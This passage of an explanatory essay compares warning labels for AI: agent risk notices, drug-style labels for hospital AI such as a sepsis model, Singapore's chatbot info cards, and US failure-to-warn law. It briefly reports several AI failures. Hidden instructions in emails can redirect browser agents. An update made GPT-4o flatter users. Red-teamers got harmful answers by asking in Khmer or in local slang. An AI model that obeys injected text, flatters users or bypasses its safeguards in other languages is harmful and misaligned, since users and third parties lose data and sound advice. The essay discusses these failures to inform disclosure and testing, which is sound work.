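A critic could object that these notices pass the risk to people who can't judge it. OpenAI tells users to turn on a labelled feature only if they understand the risks, but nobody can tell them how likely an attack is. Anthropic goes further in its help page, holding users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including purchases and messages. A person who asks an agent to sort an inbox is unlikely to spot a hidden instruction in one of the emails.

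The label may also make unlabelled features seem safer than they are. OpenAI introduced it together with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off many of ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services. The company says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison argued in June 2026 that the setting's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. That seems right, although "robust protection" is a high standard and determined attackers probably have little reason to target most people.

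OpenAI replies that some users are comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. This is a good argument in the case of Codex. A coding agent is much less useful for some tasks without network access, and a developer working on a public project may have little to lose if the agent can't reach any passwords. Banning network access would deny it to that developer in order to protect users with more at stake.

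Codex's network access is off by default, which is a better defence than the label because many people don't read warnings. The default protects even a developer who never opens the settings. Developers can also allow a few trusted sites and block the rest. The label would be much weaker without these controls, because if network access were on from the start, users would be reading about a risk they were already taking.

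Opting in protects people less when the risky feature is the whole product. Someone who installs a browser agent has already decided to let an AI use the browser, and is unlikely to uninstall it because of a safety notice. For these products, the default settings after installation matter more. A company could initially limit the agent to a short list of sites and have the user add any others. It could also put unrestricted access behind an "Advanced" link, like the one in Chrome's redesigned warning.

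A user's consent also can't cover everyone at risk. An inbox contains other people's messages, and a company's files contain its customers' details. Those people don't see the label and haven't agreed to the risk, so the user's choice doesn't justify exposing their data. Limiting what the agent can access protects them as well as the user.

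## Drug-style labels for medical AI

Unlike a developer who chooses to give Codex network access, a nurse who gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, probably had no say in choosing the software that produced it. The hospital bought the software, often as part of its patient records system, and may know little about how the maker built it or how often it is wrong.

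*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposes that AI products in healthcare carry a "responsible use" label modelled on the ones the FDA requires for prescription drugs. Those labels are long documents for doctors and pharmacists, far more detailed than the panel on a box of painkillers. The US government has required something similar for certain hospital software for two years, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

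### Eight fields from the pharmacy

The proposed label has fields for approved uses, unapproved uses, use in specific populations, warnings and precautions, potential side effects, adverse reactions, completed studies, and "ingredients", which for software means the algorithm and the data behind it. Potential side effects and adverse reactions overlap, so it would be sensible to use the first for foreseen harms and the second for harms that have happened.

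In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi explains that the label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Users need to know whether the training data include the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals worked very differently, and where the data came from, because models tend to perform worse in a new location. Manner matters most for generative models, which can do many tasks. If a developer's tests show that a model for suggesting billing codes from doctors' notes overbills for certain conditions, the label could disclose that bias and warn hospitals against using the same model to decide who gets to see a specialist.

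Ghassemi points out that doctors already rely on things they don't fully understand. Nobody is sure how acetaminophen works, and doctors can't repair an MRI scanner. They can use both safely because a regulator has certified them for particular uses, technicians service the scanner, and a reporting system tracks the drug's side effects. Many AI models go through neither approval nor long-term monitoring.

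The label might also lead developers to change the product. Ghassemi argues that developers who will have to disclose their training data won't want to admit that it came only from male chatbot users. The same kind of pressure led companies to reformulate products under Proposition 65.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Doctors may not know how acetaminophen relieves pain, but they know the safe dose and that higher doses can damage the liver, because researchers have studied one unchanging substance in a great many people. The comparison with drugs therefore supports using an AI model that nobody fully understands, but only if researchers have measured its results equally well.

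Labelling a model is harder than labelling a drug. Every tablet of a drug is chemically the same, whereas a developer may update a model several times a year. Patients vary in how they respond to a drug, but a model's performance depends on the hospital as well as the patient. For example, if one hospital orders a blood test for nearly everyone and another only for patients who look ill, a missing result means different things in the two places.

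The word "approved" is a problem too. On a drug label, it means the FDA has examined the evidence for that use. Many hospital prediction tools never go through such a review, so their makers would be listing their own intended uses under a heading that suggests official endorsement. Ghassemi wants developers and hospitals to draft the label and someone else, perhaps an agency of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to check its claims before anyone uses the model.

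American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for a purpose that isn't on its label, and often do, so even a real drug label doesn't prevent unapproved use. Nsoesie and Ghassemi have the more modest aim of making adopters of AI notice when they depart from the tested uses and take responsibility for doing so.

### Filling in a label for a sepsis alert

Epic Systems, a large American maker of health-record software, sold a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. It calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients whose data was not used to build the model. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

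One of the measures Wong and colleagues used was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Here is how the proposed label might look for that version of the model, with Michigan's results at an alert threshold of 6.

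| Field | Possible entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Flagging adults in hospital who may have sepsis | Approval, since this is only the maker's intended use |
| Ingredients | 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, 2013 to 2015 | The full formula, which was proprietary |
| Completed studies | Michigan Medicine, AUC 0.63 | Results for the hospital that is reading the label |
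| Warnings and precautions | Missed 67% of sepsis cases, so the absence of an alert is not reassuring | Rates at other thresholds |
| Potential side effects | Alert fatigue, since 18% of stays had an alert | A measurement of the fatigue itself |
| Specific populations | **Empty** | Separate results by age, sex and race, since the headline figures combine all adults |
| Adverse reactions | **Empty** | A count of patients harmed by missed or false alerts |
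| Unapproved uses | Children, whom the study did not include | Every other use that nobody has tested |

A doctor would look in the two empty fields to find out who gets hurt. A validation study like this one compares the model's scores with patient records, so it can show that the model missed 1,709 cases but not whether those patients did worse because of it. Most of them may have been fine, since doctors and nurses were watching for sepsis too. The model had the best chance of helping the patients with sepsis whom it flagged and staff had not already given timely antibiotics. There were only 183 of them, about 7% of all sepsis cases.

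A label with a single accuracy figure would also mislead some hospitals, because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. If the model caught the same share of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients elsewhere, that figure would be about 4% at a hospital where 2% of stays involved sepsis, and about 25% at one where 15% did.

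Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. The objection is fair, but it makes labelling harder, because a label would have to describe the model after tuning. According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data first. Each hospital that did so would have a slightly different version of the model, which Michigan's results would not describe.

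### The 31 fields of HTI-1

The federal requirement comes from a 2024 rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool has had to include a plain-language description of it, divided into what ONC calls source attributes.

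The rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 of these for predictive tools and lets developers mark 11 as "not available".

| Group | Fields | May be marked "not available" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
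| Steps taken to make the tool fair | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring over time | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The optional fields include everything about how a tool performs outside the data used to develop it, whether it improves patients' health, and how well it works at the reader's own hospital. ONC had reason to make these fields optional, since a developer can't report a study that nobody has done, and an honest "not available" is useful to a buyer. But a developer could fill in all 20 compulsory fields, including an AUC from its own test data as good as the one Epic reported, and leave out external validation. The label would comply with the rule but give a hospital like Michigan's far too favourable an impression of the tool.

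Software developers must supply the information only for tools they provide as part of their certified product. If a hospital adds a tool from another company or builds its own, the software only has to include fields for staff to fill in. HTI-1 also requires developers to analyse and reduce the risks of the tools they supply.

Even the routine fields on a label can reveal a problem. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the removal of the requirement, describes a tool that picked out patients for extra care. Research published in 2019 showed that it overlooked many Black patients because it used the cost of their past care as a measure of how ill they were, and less money had been spent on them. HTI-1 has one field for the value a tool produces and another for its intended use. An attentive buyer might have seen the problem on reading that the tool's output was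 "predicted cost" and its intended use was "finding the sickest patients". The fields about race would have helped less, because the tool did not use race as an input and so looked neutral.

### The FDA and the Coalition for Health AI

The FDA regulates some medical AI as devices, which must have labelling. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that the labelling cover how the device uses AI, its inputs, outputs, training data, performance and known limits, and how the manufacturer will monitor it. The draft included an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes and then make those changes without a new application each time. This is probably the closest regulators have come to a way of approving a product that changes.

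The agency's public records have included little information about the populations tested. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 692 AI devices and found that only 3.6% included the race or ethnicity of the patients studied.

Patients may eventually get labels of their own. At an FDA webcast in January 2026, researchers presented prototypes with 12 core elements for AI heart devices. Telling patients about matters such as regulatory approval, performance and a clinician's oversight raised their trust by 14% to 19%, according to *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine. Higher trust is good only if the device works well. A better test would compare a strong device with a weak one to see whether the label made patients trust the weak one less.

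Much hospital software does not go through the FDA. A 2016 law exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. For these programs, HTI-1 has been the main federal source of the information clinicians would need for that review.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, offers a voluntary model card. Developers use it to state a product's intended uses, directions, warnings and test results for usefulness, fairness and safety, and to explain how they obtained each result. According to California's letter, CHAI has introduced its cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. A hospital can insist on the card when it buys a product, but no one can make a developer complete one for a hospital that doesn't ask for it.

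### Complete on paper, rarely opened

Before HTI-1, makers gave hospitals some documentation. Jonathan Lu and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 widely used models with 220 items recommended in published reporting guidelines. The documents covered a median of 39% of the items. They consistently included the intended use and an AUC, but they reported external validation half the time or less and often omitted results by race or sex. HTI-1 partly fixed this by requiring developers to report fairness in their own test data, but it left external validation optional.

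A complete label can also be wrong. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" (serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied, and the two settled in 2024. A hospital would have struggled to check the advertised rate, because by the 3/*n* rule it would have had to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

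There is little evidence on whether anyone reads these labels. When ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop the source attributes, it wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. That absence is weak evidence that nobody had, because the requirement was less than a year old and any evidence would be in the access logs of software companies and hospitals, which have little reason to publish them. But nobody produced a study showing that ONC was wrong.

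California replied that providers had told its investigators how much they valued clear information from vendors. Hospitals had reported relying on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased, and said that important details were secret. The letter also cites a CHAI survey with over 150 responses, in which about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. This is good evidence that hospitals lack information, but not that they used the labels. California began its inquiry in 2022, before HTI-1 existed, and people who call transparency important may still not read model cards.

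ONC may also have been counting the wrong readers, although its own leaflet, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), encouraged this by presenting the information as a benefit to doctors and nurses. HTI-1 itself requires access only for "a limited set of identified users", whom a hospital could choose from its safety or purchasing staff. So a nurse who never opened the description of a sepsis model may not have had permission to open it.

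### The end of the requirement

ONC issued its final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. The rule still drops the source attributes, as proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review for Congress.

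Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary, gives ONC's reasons for removing the labels. ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers many other requirements, so it can't be compared with the value of the labels alone.

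ONC's case is strongest where a label costs money and nobody uses it. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers with fewer requirements will have more time for what their customers need. Its argument about the FDA is less convincing, since many of the tools inside health records fall outside FDA review. ONC could also have kept the information and dropped the requirement to build it into the software, for example by having developers publish each description once on a website.

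### What trained readers can and can't do

A label for doctors and nurses can be more technical than one for the public, because they know what sepsis is and many know what sensitivity means. But their training doesn't guarantee that they will interpret the numbers correctly. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students in Boston about a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Only 14 of the 61 worked out that someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease, and the most common answer was 95%. A line on the label such as "At this hospital, one in eight alerts is right" would spare clinicians the calculation.

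Clinicians can over-rely on AI, as other people do. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the predictions came with an image showing what the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The images explained individual predictions, and a label that named the bias might have worked better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that professionals will spot a bad model if they get enough information about it.

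An earlier proposal was designed more around the needs of busy clinicians. In 2020, *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* introduced a label called "Model Facts", with a sepsis model as its example. The label was meant to give clinicians guidance on when to use a prediction and when not to, within the software they already used. The paper stressed that publishing information does not make it easy to find, understand or check.

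The main advantage of professional readers is that they work in institutions. A hospital committee can read a long label once, before buying a tool, and then raise the alert threshold, restrict the tool to certain wards or refuse to buy it. Patients benefit from that decision even if no nurse sees the label. Because committee members don't see the same text every day, they don't learn to ignore it. They can also pass on to ward staff only the one or two facts they need.

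Many hospitals don't yet test their predictive models on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with better finances were more likely to have tested them.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 fields into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record how often staff override a tool. In a Texas pilot by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, AI approved 62% of requests for treatment. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. A hospital with similar figures for its own tools could itself start to fill in the "adverse reactions" field.

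When negotiating a contract, a large health system can refuse to buy a model that has no external validation, and a developer that wants the sale may pay for one. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who can test the model on local patients, so the lack of the federal label will hurt it most.

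## Singapore's information cards for chatbots

On 20 July 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries and media, published voluntary guidelines on what companies should include in a "chatbot info card", which the government compares to the label on a medicine. The card is meant to put in one place the facts that users otherwise have to search for in terms of service, privacy policies and blog posts. Someone who downloads a chatbot lacks the bargaining power of a large hospital, which can refuse to buy software that comes without a proper description.

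### From the 2024 announcement to the card

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced a more ambitious plan in July 2024, in her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week*. New guidelines would recommend that companies tell users what data went into a generative AI product, how it performed in tests, and what risks remained after the maker's safeguards. Teo compared this to the leaflet in a box of medicine. The guidelines would also set out what companies should test before release. She compared AI to a household appliance labelled as tested, and asked what a developer should have to test to earn that label.

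The government ended up publishing the two parts separately. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) came out in January and covers testing for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind a chatbot. In February MDDI (2026), Teo's ministry, told parliament that testing standards "are still developing". By May it was considering "nutrition labels" for AI applications. Teo said that Singapore might begin with a voluntary framework and see how well the labels worked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026).

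IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* apply to chatbots for customers or the public, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companions such as Replika, and customer-service bots such as Singapore Airlines'. The deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users, writes the chatbot's information card even if another company built the underlying model.

### The four fields

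| Field | What IMDA suggests including |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot can be used for | Its tasks, strengths and weaknesses, when it may give wrong information, the model it runs on, forbidden uses, age limits |
| How reliable and safe it is | For each risk, the harm, the safeguards, how the company knows they work, any remaining limits, and precautions for users |
| How user data is used and protected | What the company collects, how long it keeps it, who else gets it, whether it trains models on it, how to delete it or opt out |
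| How to report issues | Whom to contact, what to report, when to expect a reply, how the company will investigate and use the report |

IMDA chose these fields after interviewing local chatbot users, who often worried about personal data, targeted advertising and confidential work. The data field should be the easiest to fill in, because a company knows what data it intends to collect, though it is less likely to know what its product will leak. An IMDA official said in Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026) that AI agents pursuing a goal had accidentally released sensitive data in tests with South Korean partners.

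The safety field comes closest to a warning. IMDA divides the risks into five groups: harmful content, harm to younger users, dangerous advice on subjects such as health and law, emotional dependence, and errors in professional use. It suggests that companies explain, for each group, how they know their safeguards are working. This is a good question because a proper answer has to describe some evidence. But IMDA also accepts an "assurance statement", and companies need not publish scores.

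The suggestions are also optional. To meet the recommended minimum, a company needs only one "substantive disclosure" in each field, meaning a specific statement that users can act on. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify. IMDA's example of one that does is a statement that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before making important decisions. ChatGPT already displays nearly the same message, so OpenAI could complete the safety field with its existing disclaimer. A companion app could use the same statement without mentioning emotional dependence.

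This low minimum undermines one of IMDA's aims for the card, which is to let users compare chatbots as shoppers compare the sugar in two cereals. Shoppers can do that because every cereal box lists the same nutrients in the same units, but two chatbot cards could both meet the minimum with no safety disclosures in common.

New users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card before they start chatting. Afterwards they should be able to open the card from within the chatbot, for example through an information icon. Most people probably won't open it, just as few Chrome users opened the explanatory link on connection warnings, but a worried parent may well do so.

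### Unknown risks, updates and checking

No part of the card specifically covers dangers that the company has not looked for. IMDA asks companies to update the card when they discover a new risk after release, but the guidelines don't suggest a special notice, like the black triangle, for new products. The reporting field partly makes up for this, but the reports go to the company and not to a regulator that could compare them across products.

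The rule on updates has a similar weakness, because it depends on the company's own forecast of what an update will do. A company should revise its card after a change that meaningfully affects users, such as a switch to a very different model or a much looser content filter. A newer version of the same model may not need a revision if its capabilities and safeguards haven't changed significantly. Under this rule, OpenAI could have left a card unchanged when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because it expected only a subtle change.

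IMDA suggests putting a date on each card, and a version number if there is one. Users could then at least see when a card is older than the model they are using.

No outside body checks the card before publication. IMDA expects the public to measure companies against their own stated commitments, and plans to monitor how companies use the guidelines. A leak or a complaint might reveal a false statement about deleting data. An outsider would find it much harder to check a claim that a safeguard works, especially if the company has published no results.

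Deployers may not be able to check such claims either. An airline that builds its chatbot on another company's model has to disclose only what is reasonably available to it, and IMDA doesn't expect it to vouch for the model maker's internal tests. That is fair to the airline, but its passengers get a card from a company that may know little about the model, the chatbot's most important component.

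### What became of the 2024 plan

| Teo's plan in July 2024 | What Singapore has issued |
|---|---|
| Tell users what data the product used | The card covers users' own data, but IMDA does not suggest describing the model's original training data |
| Tell users the results of tests | Optional, and a description can replace the scores |
| Tell users the residual risks | Suggested, but not part of the minimum |
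| Set out what to test before release | A voluntary guide covering five risks, with no common pass mark |
| Decide what earns a "tested" label | No label for products, but a plan to accredit testing firms |

The main retreat is on test results, which companies were supposed to share with users but may now leave out. The card's voluntary status is not a retreat, because Teo already spoke of recommendations in 2024.

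IMDA's Starter Kit leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark, on the reasonable grounds that a medical diagnosis app needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. But this makes the word "tested" nearly useless to a consumer. One bank could require its chatbot to answer 99% of questions correctly and another could settle for 90%, and both could honestly say their chatbots had passed.

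The planned accreditation would not solve this problem, because it would certify testing firms rather than AI systems. Under the scheme described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm would be accredited for 12 months after checks on its competence, finances and track record. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Each assessment applies to the system as it was on the day of the assessment, and excludes later updates and emergent risks. Teo announced the programme in May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). It was due to launch by the third quarter, but there is no clear sign that it has opened.

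Singapore is also trying to make test results easier to compare. It has proposed an international standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If companies adopted the standard, a later version of the card could include results that are comparable across chatbots.

### Who has published a card

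As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published a card under the guidelines. Reports differ on what the companies agreed to do. The Straits Times wrote that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe would roll out their own cards within 12 months. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), IMDA said only that these organisations intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over that period.

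The companies' own statements fit the weaker version. IMDA's *Annex* of launch quotations has statements from five of them. All five welcomed the guidelines or the principle of transparency, but none promised a card or gave a date. Teo (2026) described the most concrete plan in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*, saying that Google would bring together key information about its Gemini app. OpenAI gave feedback on the draft but was not among the companies named at the launch.

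Some chatbots already have part of what a card needs. DBS tells users of its two chatbots that they are dealing with generative AI and lets them ask for a human, Singapore Law Watch reports. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, a one-page sheet for a government chatbot, comes closer to a full card. It explains that the chatbot can point people to government support but can't decide whether they are eligible. It also includes a feedback link, a warning that translations may be imperfect, and an instruction not to share personal information. But it doesn't cover safety tests or what happens to conversations, and it never plainly states that an answer may be wrong.

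A help page from HealthHub, Singapore's public health portal, shows why having the data terms in one place would be useful. HealthHub tells users that conversations with its chatbot "remain anonymous", and then that the service may collect them, including any personal information users choose to share. Both statements may be true if HealthHub doesn't attach a name to the conversation. But a patient who types her name and diagnosis gives up much of that anonymity, and a good card would include a sentence explaining this.

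### What gets lost between a system card and a consumer card

The info card is the latest in a line of documents that began in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a proposal for specialists by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The paper suggested that every trained model come with a short document on its intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance for different groups of people. One example was a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender. This kind of card suits a product with one task, because the reader can see what counts as an error.

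Chatbots have no single task, so developers began to publish system cards, such as the one for GPT-4. These are much longer and also cover safeguards and dangerous capabilities. They are useful to researchers, journalists and companies that build on a model, but too long for most users.

Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, contain much that a consumer version leaves out. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue compiled by outside researchers, summarises the technical record. Google DeepMind tested the model's ability to act autonomously and to reason about how to reach its goals, including by deception, and concluded that it had not reached the company's thresholds for dangerous capability in either area. The index refers readers to the system card for the full test results and notes that Google mentions external testers of the Gemini app without naming them.

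Google's *Our approach*, a page for users of the app, is much simpler. It warns that language models can produce false or invented statements, and says that staff and external raters look for "unknown issues". Few consumer pages mention that such issues exist. But the page doesn't tell users how long the raters and staff looked or what they tried.

Most users lose little when a card omits the results on autonomy, since they can't do anything about them. Omitting failure rates matters more. A card could express OpenAI's "emotional reliance" figure for GPT-5.4 as about one reply in 3,100. If these replies were spread evenly among users, someone who gets ten replies a day would receive roughly one a year. But lonely people who confide in the chatbot will almost certainly get more of them. So even a rate in plain language needs a note about who is most at risk, and those people would find the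 note more useful than the rate.

A good card would therefore include the information from a system card that users can act on. If most problems occurred in late-night voice chats, for example, that would belong on the card ahead of any benchmark score. IMDA seems to agree, since it asks for information that helps users adjust their behaviour or settings. But a company can write such advice only if it has studied how its chatbot fails in use, and the minimum does not require that.

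### Filling in the safety field

Automated tests could give every card a comparable safety result. For content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, the Starter Kit recommends AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark sends a system thousands of prompts in twelve categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Software assesses the replies, and the system receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of replies can break the rules. The grade would fit on a card, and companies could rerun the test after every update.

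None of the benchmark's twelve categories is sycophancy, and version 1.0 uses single prompts rather than long conversations, so the flattering update to GPT-4o could have earned the same grade as the version before it. Yet a reader will take "Excellent" as a judgement on the whole chatbot. The Starter Kit's own list covers false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. It leaves out emotional dependence, although the card's guidelines include a question about how companies know their safeguards against it work.

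A test can also miss a failure in a category it covers. In January 2026 Singapore held a red-teaming challenge for more than 80 experts from across Asia, including linguists and sociologists. Teo said at the card's launch that some teams found a harmful request that was refused in English but answered in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. Others got past the safeguards with casual local phrasing.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests in English but 1 in 5 in Khmer, and that 2% of harmful requests are in Khmer and the rest are in English. An English-only test would give a failure rate of 0.1%. The true rate would be about 0.5%, and four out of five failures would happen in Khmer. Running more English tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

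IMDA is developing benchmarks for Singapore and the rest of South-East Asia, which should catch some of these failures. It offers no standard benchmark for data leaks or biased decisions, because both depend too much on what each app does. For example, a bank's chatbot may see account records, while a museum's has no private data to leak.

Telling users about a weakness can also help attackers. A warning that a chatbot's safeguards work less well in Khmer would be as useful to someone who wants forbidden instructions as to a Cambodian parent. IMDA sensibly lets companies withhold details that could expose a system to attack, but a company could use the same reason to withhold almost any embarrassing result. One compromise would be to list the languages the company has tested. Parents could draw their own conclusions, and attackers would learn little that they couldn't find out by trying.

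Another approach replaces the grade with written descriptions under fixed headings. In *AI Risk Profiles* (2023), Eli Sherman and Ian Eisenberg proposed a standard document that describes a system's risks and the measures against them in nine categories, including privacy, security, fairness and misuse. They used public information to fill in the template for several well-known systems. They intended the profiles to help buyers and regulators decide which systems needed a closer look, so the profiles are longer and more technical than a consumer card.

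Fixed headings make omissions visible, which is one clear advantage over Singapore's card. If a company provided no information about its companion app under "emotional dependence", readers would see the blank. But written descriptions are harder to compare than grades, and profiles compiled from public information will lack detail wherever a company has published little. A list of headings also can't include a danger nobody has thought of.

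The two approaches would work better together. A card could list a fixed set of risks and show whether the company had tested for each one and, if so, in which languages and at what conversation lengths. An entry such as "Emotional dependence: not tested" would be short, easy to understand and hard to dispute, and it would give the company a reason to run the test.

### Whether a card raises trust it hasn't earned

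IMDA hopes public trust will grow along with the use of generative AI. It also says the aim is informed use, not "blind faith or excessive scepticism". These aims conflict if people trust a chatbot more merely because it has a card.

Experiments on certification labels suggest that this could happen. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. A label significantly increased people's trust and willingness to use the AI in both kinds of scenario. The interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy, but less so their doubts about how well the AI performed.

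*In Seal We Trust?* by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) reports a more mixed result. Seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that holds in Singapore, a card associated with the government could reassure people who trust the government, even though nobody in government has checked its contents. IMDA could reduce this risk by requiring a line such as "The company wrote this card and no regulator has verified it."

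Both studies tested marks of approval. An info card may contain bad news, so it could just as well lower trust. The studies also measured how much people said they trusted a system, not whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. IMDA's guidelines draw on interviews about what users want to know, but report no experiment on whether a card changes what users do.

That evidence will matter if Singapore considers making the card compulsory. In September a member of parliament, Cassandra Lee, asked whether the government would require disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI replied that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline, and that any further steps would depend on how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. Counting the cards in July 2027 would show only whether companies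 had taken part. To find out whether the cards work, IMDA could ask a few companies to show them to randomly chosen new users, then compare how often people with and without a card share sensitive data, change their privacy settings or report a problem.

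## Injury lawsuits and the duty to warn of unknown risks

A company that leaves a danger off Singapore's voluntary card breaks no rule. In the United States, an injured user can sue a company for failure to warn even if no statute required a warning. The court must decide, often years after the sale, what the company should have told users, given what it knew or could have found out at the time of the sale.

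### What an injured person has to prove

Product law varies from state to state, but the injured person generally has to prove that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Courts expect a maker to know what an expert in its field would know, so a drug company can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the medical journals.

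A warning can be inadequate because of its content or because few people would notice it. "May cause irritation" is not enough for a cleaning fluid that can blind someone, and neither is an accurate warning on page 40 of a manual. Makers don't have to warn that knives cut, and they may not have to warn trained users about the hazards of their trade. In 2008 the Supreme Court of California ruled against an air-conditioning technician who sued over a toxic gas that some refrigerants give off when they burn, because a trained technician should have known about it. OpenAI might argue that programmers who give Codex network access should also know the risks.

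The hardest part of a failure-to-warn lawsuit is often proving that the warning would have made a difference. Many states presume that the injured person would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the maker shows otherwise. California's courts have not generally adopted this presumption. Psychologists would consider the presumption generous to the injured person, since at most four of the 84 people in the filing-cabinet experiment acted on the label's text.

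Whether courts presume that people would have followed a warning matters a lot when warnings work only some of the time. Suppose a product injures 100 people and a good label would have prevented 10 of those injuries. If courts presume that everyone would have followed the label, the company may have to pay all 100 people. If each person must prove that the label would more likely than not have prevented their injury, and has no evidence beyond the 10% rate, the company may pay nobody. The missing label caused 10 injuries, so the company would pay too much under the first rule and too little under the second.

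Many states also require a maker to warn about dangers it discovers after the sale. Courts commonly ask how serious the risk is, whether the maker can identify the users, and whether a warning would reach them in time to help. Unlike a ladder company, which usually doesn't know who owns its ladders, a chatbot company can message every account holder within hours. It would therefore struggle to argue that a later warning was impractical.

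### Dangers that nobody could have known about

In 1982 the Supreme Court of New Jersey made companies liable even for dangers they could not have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of it when they sold the products. The workers disputed this claim, but the court held that it was no defence even if true.

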